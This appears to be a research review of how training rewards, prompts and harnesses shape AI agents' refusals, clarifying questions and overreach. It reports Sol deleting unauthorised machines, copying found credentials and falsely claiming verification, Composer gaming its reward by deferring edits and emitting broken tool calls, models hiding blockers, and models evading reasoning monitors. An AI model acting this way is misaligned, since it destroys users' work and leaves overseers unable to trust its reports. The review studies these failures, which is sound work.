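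The effect is smaller in stronger models but does not disappear. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models that process images harmless tools, such as one for zooming in. The rate of failed refusals rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.7 it rose from 20.8 to 25.5 percent, and for GPT-5.4 from 14.6 to 16.8 percent. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image raised the rate as much as a real one, so the tool's output was not the main cause.

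Written instructions can have this effect too. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents "skills", reusable notes on how to do a kind of task. The notes raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points and unsafe actions on harmful requests by the same amount. The researchers then revised the notes over 100 rounds, keeping revisions that improved performance on harmless tasks. Success rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions by another 4.9. Selecting for task success thus reduced caution without changing the model's weights, so a KL penalty would not have applied.

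### Separating the tool from the training

These studies show that tools can weaken refusal, but they cannot rule out a further effect of training. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They tested Qwen models without a search tool, with the tool but no new training, and with the tool after PPO training that rewarded exact answers to about 79,000 ordinary questions. The trained and untrained agents had the same instructions and search engine, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on two sets of plainly harmful requests, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT.

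| Model and test | No search tool | Search tool, no new training | Search tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, RRB | 29.8 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, StrongREJECT | 31.3 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 7B, RRB | 16.2 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 7B, StrongREJECT | 14.3 | 27.3 | 36.3 |

Adding the search tool and training the model each increased harm in every row. The tool accounts for more than half of the total rise in three of the four rows, and training added between 3 and 12 points. The smallest training effect, 3.3 points, is only about twice the standard deviation between repeated tests. On a third set, built from jailbreak prompts, the models already responded harmfully more than 80 percent of the time, which left little room for either step to increase harm. However, a 14B Qwen model was about as safe with search as without it.

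Training may increase harmful responses partly by making the agent search more. Zhan and colleagues found that the trained 7B agent searched more often on harmful requests and that more of its searches were unsafe. Blocking unsafe queries reduced its harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 36.3 to 31.1 percent. This reversed over half of the increase from training but little of the increase from the search tool. On RRB, blocking barely helped the 3B agent, so unsafe queries cannot be the whole explanation.

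Unlike Yang and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues saw harm rise without a trigger. The two teams used different requests, prompts and judges, and Yang and colleagues' starting models refused almost all harmful requests in normal use, so a small weakening of refusal may not have shown up. Neither comparison shows which part of training causes the harm. That would require training the same agent on the same questions with different rewards.

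### Rewarding safe queries

In SafeSearch, Zhan and colleagues change the reward and mix the ordinary questions with about 12,000 potentially harmful prompts. On these prompts, an unsafe final answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. A judge model also rates each search query, adding 1 if it is safe and subtracting 3.5 if it is unsafe, with later queries counting slightly less. The method applies each query's score at the end of that query, so training can link the score to that search instead of the whole response.

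The share of the 7B agent's responses that were harmful fell from 32.4 to 6.7 percent on RRB, from 36.3 to 3.3 percent on StrongREJECT and from 87.3 to 15.6 percent on the jailbreak prompts. The agent answered ordinary questions as accurately as the one trained on correct answers alone. On RRB and StrongREJECT, it was safer than the original model without search.

Most of the improvement came from scoring the final answer. Without the query term, harmful responses still fell to 10.2, 9.5 and 23.8 percent. The query term's further contribution is surprising given its weight of 0.01. After scaling, an unsafe first query lowers the reward by less than 0.02 points, while the best final answer adds 2.

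The lowest harm rates, between 2.7 and 5.9 percent, came from a version that rewarded safe final answers but ignored both queries and helpfulness. That agent searched on fewer than 2 percent of the StrongREJECT and jailbreak prompts, and its safe answers were much less helpful. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that SafeSearch leaves the agent's intermediate reasoning unsupervised, where a harmful goal can turn into a series of innocent-looking searches. A reward that rates each query separately could approve them all.

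## Clarifying questions under success rewards

The backup agent gains nothing by asking which folder the user means, because asking ends the attempt. If the training environment includes someone who replies, the same outcome reward may encourage questions, because the agent can ask, delete the right folder and earn the full reward.

### When asking pays

As before, p is the chance that acting at once succeeds. Let q be the chance that a question gets a useful answer, p′ the chance of success after that answer, and k the cost of asking, such as a penalty for extra steps. With no penalty for failure, acting at once earns p on average. If an unanswered question ends the attempt with no reward, asking earns q·p′ − k. Asking therefore pays when:

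q·p′ − k > p

In the backup task, five of the seven guesses succeeded, so p is about 0.71. Suppose a simulated user answers 95 percent of questions, the agent deletes the right folder 98 percent of the time after getting an answer, and each question reduces the reward by 0.05. The expected reward for asking is then 0.95 × 0.98 − 0.05, or about 0.88, which is higher than for guessing. If the user answers only 70 percent of questions, the expected reward for asking falls to about 0.64, and guessing does better. The two are equal when the user answers about 78 percent of questions.

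In the group of eight rollouts, if the one that asks gets an answer and succeeds, it earns 0.95 and its advantage rises from −1.29 to +0.48. A successful guess has a slightly higher advantage, +0.60, but the seven guesses average −0.07 because two of them fail.

Some environments let the agent continue when no answer arrives. It can then guess, so the expected reward for asking is q·p′ + (1 − q)·p − k, which exceeds p when q·(p′ − p) > k. With the same numbers, asking raises the expected reward once the user answers more than about 19 percent of questions. In both versions, however, asking is worthwhile only if the answer raises the chance of passing the check by more than k. If the check does not depend on what the user would have said, the agent has no reason to ask, even when the user always answers.

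### Outcome rewards with a simulated user

Li and colleagues trained models with their CIGAsk method on questions about financial tables and text. About 16 percent of the questions were ambiguous, for example because a table covered two years and the question didn't specify which. GPT-4o played a user who knew the intended meaning but revealed it only in reply to a specific clarifying question. The outcome reward measured word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

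With this reward alone, the share of ambiguous questions on which a 7B Qwen model asked for clarification rose from zero to only 8.7 percent. The increase fits the condition, since useful answers were available. It may have been small because the starting model so rarely asked, and the KL penalty also pulled the model back toward that behavior.

CIGAsk adds two terms to the reward. An information term compares the probability a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply. An ambiguity bonus adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question. It subtracts 0.3 when the model answers an ambiguous question without asking, or asks about a clear one. The table shows the effect of each term, with answers scored from 0 to 100.

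| Reward | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 65.7 |
| Outcome and information term | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.3 |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 70.0 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 76.8 |

The bonus mainly made the model ask more often, while the information term made the answers more useful. Leaving out the information term hardly changed how often a 3B model asked, but the answer score after asking fell to nearly zero. The bonus also improved question quality. Without it, questions failed about twice as often, typically because the model answered its own question without waiting or merely restated the request.

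The fully trained 7B model still asked for clarification too often. Clear questions far outnumber ambiguous ones in this data, so at the rates in the table, about three in five of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. A Gemma model trained with the same method was more selective, asking for clarification on about 81 percent of ambiguous questions and only 3 percent of clear ones. The bonus requires labels that identify the ambiguous questions, and ordinary training data often lacks these labels.

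Li and colleagues also varied the quality of the simulated user, which in effect tests q. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of ambiguous questions when the user was a 7B Qwen model, but on only 46.2 percent when it was a 3B model. In a check of eight cases, the 7B user's reply matched the intended meaning in all eight, and the 3B user's reply matched it in one. Poor replies reduced the information term as well as the chance of a correct answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome reward. The agent received the ambiguity bonus for asking regardless of the user's reply, which may be why the rate did not fall further.

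An outcome reward can also fail to teach an agent to respect the user's time. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a 36B model requests with important details removed and a tool for asking the user questions. In one task, the agent had to find the functions in a software project that needed changing. When it was rewarded only for task performance, its task score rose from 38.6 to 56.8, but its interaction score fell from 43.7 to 42.5. The share of sessions in which it followed users' preferences about questions also fell, from 69 to 57 percent. On a web research task, its interaction score rose by two points, but it again followed preferences less often.

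The interaction score measures how much effort a session demands of the user, not how often the agent asks questions. A session counts as good only if the user can answer every question from the original detailed request. Sun and colleagues then penalized questions that were hard to answer and rewarded the agent for following preferences. The interaction score on the software task rose to 75.6, with almost no loss in task performance.

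### Losing a question that pays

Training may not reliably preserve clarifying questions even when the reward favors them. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied shopping conversations in which a user refers to something like "that jacket" when several are in view. The model could name an item or ask up to three questions, each about one attribute such as brand or price. A scripted user always answered truthfully. Naming the right item earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 1, and each question subtracted 0.1. With two candidates left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then naming the right one earns 0.9.

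Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 52 percent of the conversations that needed none and failed to ask in 74 percent of the ambiguous ones. SFT then taught it to imitate an ideal questioner that knew the right item. After SFT, it asked in every ambiguous conversation and in no clear one, and its average reward was 0.938. Further training with GRPO on the reward described above lowered the average to 0.926 across five runs.

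Most of the variation between runs came from one run that stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the conversations that needed two or more. On the main test set, every run asked at least one question when the request was ambiguous. But the averages reported for a smaller development set imply that one run never asked any, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

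Training removed the second question even though the reward favored it and a KL penalty (β = 0.04) discouraged moving away from a starting model that asked it. Fewer than a tenth of the training conversations needed more than one question, so the model had little practice with such conversations. GRPO also scores each rollout as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish a useful question from a redundant one in the same conversation.

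Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoided this loss without changing the reward. They froze the SFT model, had it propose both a question and an answer at each turn, and trained a separate component to choose between them. This component also tracked which items the user's replies had ruled out. All five runs ended at about 0.940. In conversations that needed two questions, the system asked exactly two and named the right item 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GRPO. The task was easier than most real ones because the model received a list of candidate items, which contained only one item when the request was clear.

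### Rewarding the question itself

Some projects reward good questions instead of task success. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 25,000 synthetic conversations about travel and restaurant bookings, all containing ambiguities. The reward depended on whether the output had the required format and how highly another language model rated its question, not on whether the booking was completed.

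In simulated bookings, the success rate nevertheless rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. Acikgoz and colleagues did not train a comparison model on booking success alone, so we can't tell from their experiment how an outcome reward would have affected the model's questions. A comparison model they trained on pairs of conversations, one with the necessary question and one without it, reached a success rate of 45.7 percent, so much of the gain may come from the training conversations rather than from reinforcement learning. The reward also had no penalty for unnecessary questions, which they acknowledge could lead a model to ask too many.

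A judge's opinion of a question can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to ask questions on behalf of agents serving retail and airline customers. Without its questions, the agents completed 15.4 percent of tasks. They completed 13.2 percent when the small model was trained to ask questions that a judge rated highly, and 17.8 percent when it was rewarded for how much each reply raised the model's confidence in the customer's true goal. These differences in success rate are small for a test of 165 tasks. The second reward also reduced the number of questions per task to 1.3, from 4.2 before training.

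Deng and colleagues also trained with a stricter simulated user, which gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the user had revealed the customer's goal in reply to any vague question, q in the condition would have been high for bad questions as well as good ones, and the model could have earned the reward without learning to ask good questions.

In software work, users often cannot answer the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from real bug reports and gave the shortened reports to a coding agent. Before the agent started, a separate model wrote questions, and GPT-5 answered them from the original report where it could. The table shows results for 250 reports, including those for CLARITI, an 8B model the researchers trained to write the questions.

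| Information available to the coding agent | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened report only | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, but it asked far fewer questions. Each of its questions raised the success rate by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5's. A reward of 1 per fixed bug would therefore favor asking CLARITI's questions as long as the penalty for each was less than about 0.048.

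Rewarding fixed bugs would have required a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead rewarded questions that were not redundant, were specific to the report, had answers in the original report, and asked for the kinds of information that best predicted success. Even so, the original report answered only about 37 percent of CLARITI's questions.

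Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4 percent. The share of questions that were answerable fell only to 34 percent, which can't easily explain such a large drop. A version trained with SFT alone had a slightly higher share than CLARITI, but it asked half as many questions and fixed just 24.2 percent of the bugs. The number of useful answers therefore probably matters more than the share of answerable questions.

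### What answers would do for current agents

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that manages an agent's tools and context. Some task versions left out the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files were off limits).

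Nobody replied when an agent asked a question. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result when given the full instructions. The last column of the table shows how much this changed the share of tasks that agents completed within the constraints.

| Missing from the instructions | Completed | Completed within the constraints | Runs that asked | Estimated gain from answers |
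|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

The agents asked least when the constraints were missing, and a reward for completion alone would give them no reason to ask in that case. They completed about as many tasks without the constraints as with them, so p and p′ are nearly equal and asking can only lower the reward. If the check also enforced the constraints, p would be 0 and p′ about 0.77, so asking would raise the expected reward even if users seldom answered.

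When the instructions omit the goal, a reward for task completion alone favors asking clarifying questions. At most about 20 percent of the runs that did not ask completed the task, compared with 77 percent of runs with full instructions. If each question reduces the reward by 0.05 and an unanswered question ends the attempt, asking yields a higher expected reward once users answer about a third of the time.

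Training on task completion would be expected to produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish the cause. It could also arise because a missing goal is easier to notice than an unstated constraint. The harness also made a large difference. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three.

The estimated gains assume that users answer fully and that the agent then works as well as if it had received full instructions from the start. They include only runs in which the agent asked a clarifying question. In the tasks with missing constraints, those runs accounted for 4 percent of the failures that full instructions could have prevented, so agents that asked more often could gain much more.

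When it is unclear which record to change, an agent that acts before asking can do damage that a later question won't undo. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents changed data before asking in 38.8 percent of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, the rate of unnecessary questions ranged from 2.6 to 17.3 percent across models, so encouraging agents to ask more in general would also have a drawback.

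### Cursor's Composer

When mistakes score below 0, an agent can benefit from asking a clarifying question even if it has no use for the answer. Cursor encountered this problem with Composer, the coding model in its AI code editor.

Cursor trains Composer partly on real use, converting users' reactions to the current version into rewards and updating the model as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post, that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

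Some of this behavior was desirable, since Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid hasty edits. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −2 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. If an edit based on a vague request has a 60 percent chance of being kept, editing at once scores −0.2 on average, so asking is better. Once the user's answer raises that chance to 95 percent, editing scores 0.85 on average and becomes the better choice.

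Jackson and colleagues write that in Composer's case "the incentive never reverses". They blame a quirk in the reward function but do not describe it. A reward in which edits can lose points but never gain any, for example, would have this effect. A question would then score at least as well as any edit, however clear the request, so the reward would never push the editing rate back up.

Composer learned to exploit a similar gap by producing broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Discarded examples were not directly reinforced, but training made ordinary failures less likely, and some of their probability may have shifted to broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

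This is a company's account of its own system, without a controlled experiment, but it shows that asking more questions isn't always a sign of better judgment. Although Composer's users could answer its questions, asking gave Composer an advantage because it avoided a penalty, whether or not the answers improved the code.

### The same reward on different tasks

The influence of the environment is easier to see when the training tasks change but the reward stays the same. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model often noticed that a request lacked a necessary detail but acted anyway. Its reasoning identified the missing detail in 95 percent of incomplete requests, but it asked the user in only 65 percent. In one case, it concluded that it should ask for a phone number, then called the tool with a made-up one.

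The model was trained twice with GRPO and a binary reward, once on existing tool-use data and once on a modified set. In some of the modified tasks, the agent had to ask for a missing detail, look it up, or decline because no suitable tool existed. The table compares the two trained models with the starting model.

| Measure | Starting model | Existing tasks | Modified tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool calls, no tool available | 59.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% |
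| Invented tool calls, only an irrelevant tool available | 28.2% | 37.2% | 26.6% |
| Correct choice between calling a tool, asking and declining | 66.4% | 66.9% | 71.7% |

The model invented more tool calls after training on the existing tasks, but fewer after training with the same reward on the modified tasks. Factors other than the environment also mattered. In a longer version of the training, the user supplied the missing detail and the agent earned its reward only after making the correct call. The model again became better at choosing when to ask, but it invented calls in 62.2 percent of cases with no tool available, more than before training. Lu and colleagues reduced this to 56.1 percent by adding a term that scored how well each part of a response fit the situation.

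The reward and the environment together therefore determine whether training suppresses or encourages questions. To predict which will happen, a developer needs to know not only the reward formula but also whether users answer, whether their answers help the agent pass the check, and how serious a mistake would be. A KL penalty doesn't correct a bad combination of reward and environment, and it makes asking harder to learn for a model that rarely asks questions before training.

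## OpenAI's coding agents and actions beyond the user's request

Training with a simulated user can also teach a coding agent to leave other people's work alone. The agent often works in a folder that its user is editing at the same time, so it comes across changes it did not make. It can work around them, ask about them or undo them. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered a user's edits partway through a task.

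### A simulated user who edits files

When training GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a simulated user that made edits conflicting with the model's work. The model received a reward if it did not revert those edits.

OpenAI doesn't explain the earlier habit of reverting users' edits, but it may have come from training environments where the agent worked alone. Any unexpected change there is probably a side effect of the agent's own commands, so reverting it harms no one and may help the tests pass. An agent that learned this would also revert a real user's edits, which would be spillover. In that case, a KL penalty that kept the new model close to an earlier Codex model would have preserved the habit.

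Suppose an agent passes the tests in 80 percent of attempts when it reverts the user's edits and in 60 percent when it works around them. If the only reward is 1 point for passing, reverting earns 0.2 more on average. Adding a bonus of 0.3 for leaving the edits in place raises the average reward for working around them to 0.9, compared with 0.8 for reverting. An agent that leaves the edits alone and stops to ask earns only the 0.3 bonus. The new reward therefore encourages the agent to pass the tests in a safer way, but not to stop and ask.

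OpenAI encouraged questions separately. It added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

### Scores across versions

To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test in which the agent must complete a coding task without overwriting changes that testers planted in its workspace. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the blog bayesiansapien (2026), which relays Ken Huang's analysis of OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-5.6 family consists of the flagship model, Sol, and two smaller models, Terra and Luna.

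| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI retests older models for each new card, which may explain GPT-5.5's two scores. The first three models' scores are too close for their order to mean much. GPT-5.5 improved more clearly at distinguishing its own work from the user's. Its score for undoing only its own changes was 0.52, up from 0.18 for an earlier model, according to bayesiansapien. The score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

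Sol did worse than GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attempts without an overwrite, the failure rate rose from 12 to 17 percent. But OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those instructions so that the model could work more independently, and tried to train the same care into it instead. Sol's lower score may mean only that training did not fully replace the instructions. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the change of method but found a decline on this particular test alarming.

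Both models completed the task without overwriting the user's changes in 44 percent of attempts, so this combined score does not show the decline. Among attempts that left those changes intact, Sol completed about 53 percent and GPT-5.5 about 50 percent, so Sol's higher completion rate offset its more frequent overwriting.

### Overreach in GPT-5.6 Sol

Overwriting files is one example of a wider problem that OpenAI describes in the same card. In coding work, Sol went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low. OpenAI attributes this to two causes: the model was overeager to complete the task, and it assumed that it could do anything the user had not clearly prohibited.

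In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the card calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

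In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine. Sol also updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

The virtual-machine case resembles the backup task, and a program that checked only whether three machines were gone would reward the substitution. However, OpenAI observed this behavior in internal use, and the example does not show which rewards Sol received in training.

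OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 by having both models continue partly completed coding sessions from its internal use, starting from the same points. Another model simulated the results of their commands, and an automated monitor rated the severity of any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. It did not observe Sol at level 4, which requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

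Both models continued the same sessions, so Sol's higher rate cannot come from users giving it riskier tasks or wider permissions. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some of the rise in level 3 actions may still reflect better detection, because the monitor relies on a model's written reasoning. In a separate test of destructive actions, OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which made them easier to detect.

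OpenAI suspects that part of the rise comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely. The effects could be stronger when the system prompt emphasized persistence.

Sol was much more reliable when it had written rules on when to ask for confirmation. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, the developer's instructions include such rules. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations, all within 0.02 of GPT-5.5's scores. This suggests that Sol follows stated boundaries more reliably than those it has to infer, although OpenAI also saw it get around explicit restrictions that blocked its task.

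OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, where an agent avoids work by asking for unnecessary confirmation. Cursor's Composer behaved similarly, putting off risky edits by asking questions.

### Deleted files in July

Within days of the card's publication on July 9, 2026, developers reported that Sol had deleted their data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) collected several of their posts. Matt Shumer, founder of the startup OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos reported losing a whole production database, and Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups. The newspaper cautioned that such posts do not show how common the problem was or prove that the model was at fault.

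Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, soon gave an explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), after OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports. In the most common case, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox to limit what its commands could reach and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to define a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, a setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the change applied to one command but not to the later one that deleted `$HOME`.

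Permissions mattered here. OpenAI had explained in February that Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox that restricts file edits to the current workspace, so the same mistake should have failed inside the sandbox. Full access carries risks, as Techzine noted, but users did not expect deletions like these.

OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even without a sandbox. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company was updating its documentation, steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards. It also promised a detailed account of what went wrong.

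In the virtual machine case, Sol recognized that it had not found the machines the user named and went ahead anyway. In the `$HOME` case, it was apparently trying to delete its own temporary folder, which needs no permission. A more careful agent would have checked the path first, but the error is at least partly a failure of skill, so it is weak evidence that training reduced caution. Sottiaux's explanation also covers only the most common cause and does not obviously account for a deleted production database.

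### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of overreach that drew on lessons from an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the permitted targets. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, Sol went beyond them in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

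The 48 percent figure is consistent with OpenAI's description of Sol's overreach as rare, because ordinary coding sessions present opportunities to overreach much less often than tasks chosen for their difficulty. Even if a model shows no overreach in 100 cases, its true rate on such cases could still be as high as about 3 percent.

In a separate safety overview, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in workplace tests. Several changes could explain the improvement, including "alignment values training", which has a section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra is also more capable, so it may more often find a permitted way to finish a difficult task. Comparisons across the company's system cards need some care because OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations after the launch.

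GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

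The same rewards could lead to both fewer improper actions and more unmentioned obstacles. Suppose a task depends on a missing file. The agent can exceed its permissions to get a copy, report that the file is missing, or submit work that hides the problem. If training penalizes exceeding permissions and the grader sometimes misses the concealment, hiding the problem earns more reward on average than reporting it. OpenAI had tried to counter this incentive in GPT-5 by rewarding honest reports. It is unknown whether the incentive operated in GPT-6.2's training.

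Other findings from the card make the lower number of improper actions less reassuring. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real work. A monitor that relies on written reasoning, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6, may also miss some of what a model does if the model is good at evading such monitors.

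### An independent benchmark

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents from different developers: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. The study ran them with six underlying models on 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs in total.

In one task, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. The success check tests whether the junk was removed, so an outcome reward based on it would have given those agents full credit.

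Qu and colleagues count a run as overeager if the agent changes something outside the scope of the request or reads a sensitive location that the request does not cover. They determine this by applying fixed rules to records of the agent's commands and tool calls and to copies of the files from before and after the run. They tested each candidate task with cautious, moderate and overeager scripts, and kept it only if it could be completed without any violation and the overeager script produced violations that the cautious one did not.

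They then compared the rules with a human reviewer's judgments on 50 runs. The rules flagged every run the reviewer considered overeager, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of task.

Claude Code was overeager much more often when the prompt did not state what the agent was allowed to do. Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 76 tasks, identical except that one included this statement. With the model GLM-4.6, Claude Code was overeager in none of the 76 tasks with the statement and in 13, or 17.1 percent, without it. Removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7.

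The paired prompts were otherwise identical, so removing the statement probably caused the increase. The usual size of the increase is less certain, because the researchers selected these tasks by hand. When they varied the tasks more widely, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax's rate without the statement also varied, from 21.1 percent with one random seed to 6.6 percent with another.

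Sol's score for avoiding overwrites could have dropped five points even if its training did not make it more reckless. OpenAI removed its cautionary instructions between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Qu and colleagues show that removing a few lines about permission can make an unchanged model less careful.

The software around the model mattered even more than the prompt. The table shows the percentage of overeager runs across the 500 tasks for three models that ran in all four products, along with the average share of tasks completed.

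| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three harnesses ran with permissive settings. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The model's weights were the same in both, so its training cannot explain the difference. The results don't describe how Claude Code behaves with its permission checks on. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the harness similarly affected how often agents asked.

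OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, so asking for approval did not obviously make the agents less useful. But Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, and an agent that waits for approval may be especially likely to time out. OpenHands' advantage in completed tasks could be smaller in practice.

How often an agent is overeager also depends on the model. Within Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager more than twice as often as MiniMax-M2.7. Training probably contributes to such gaps, but these models come from different companies and differ in far more than their rewards.

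### Rewards, prompts and permissions

OpenAI's simulated-user training is the most direct sign in this history that rewards affect overreach. The company saw a destructive habit, rewarded the model for avoiding it during reinforcement learning, and reported a high score for the resulting model. But it introduced new instructions at the same time, and the later drop in the score with GPT-5.6 suggests that those instructions may have contributed to the earlier result. Even a clear success would show only that a reward can reduce overreach, and would leave open whether rewarding task success had caused it.

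Comparing Sol and GPT-5.5 on identical sessions provides better evidence about the rise in overreach. Because both models started from the same situation, the user's prompt and permissions are unlikely to explain the difference between them. Any change OpenAI made between the two models could still explain it, including changes to data, rewards, safety training and the amount of reasoning.

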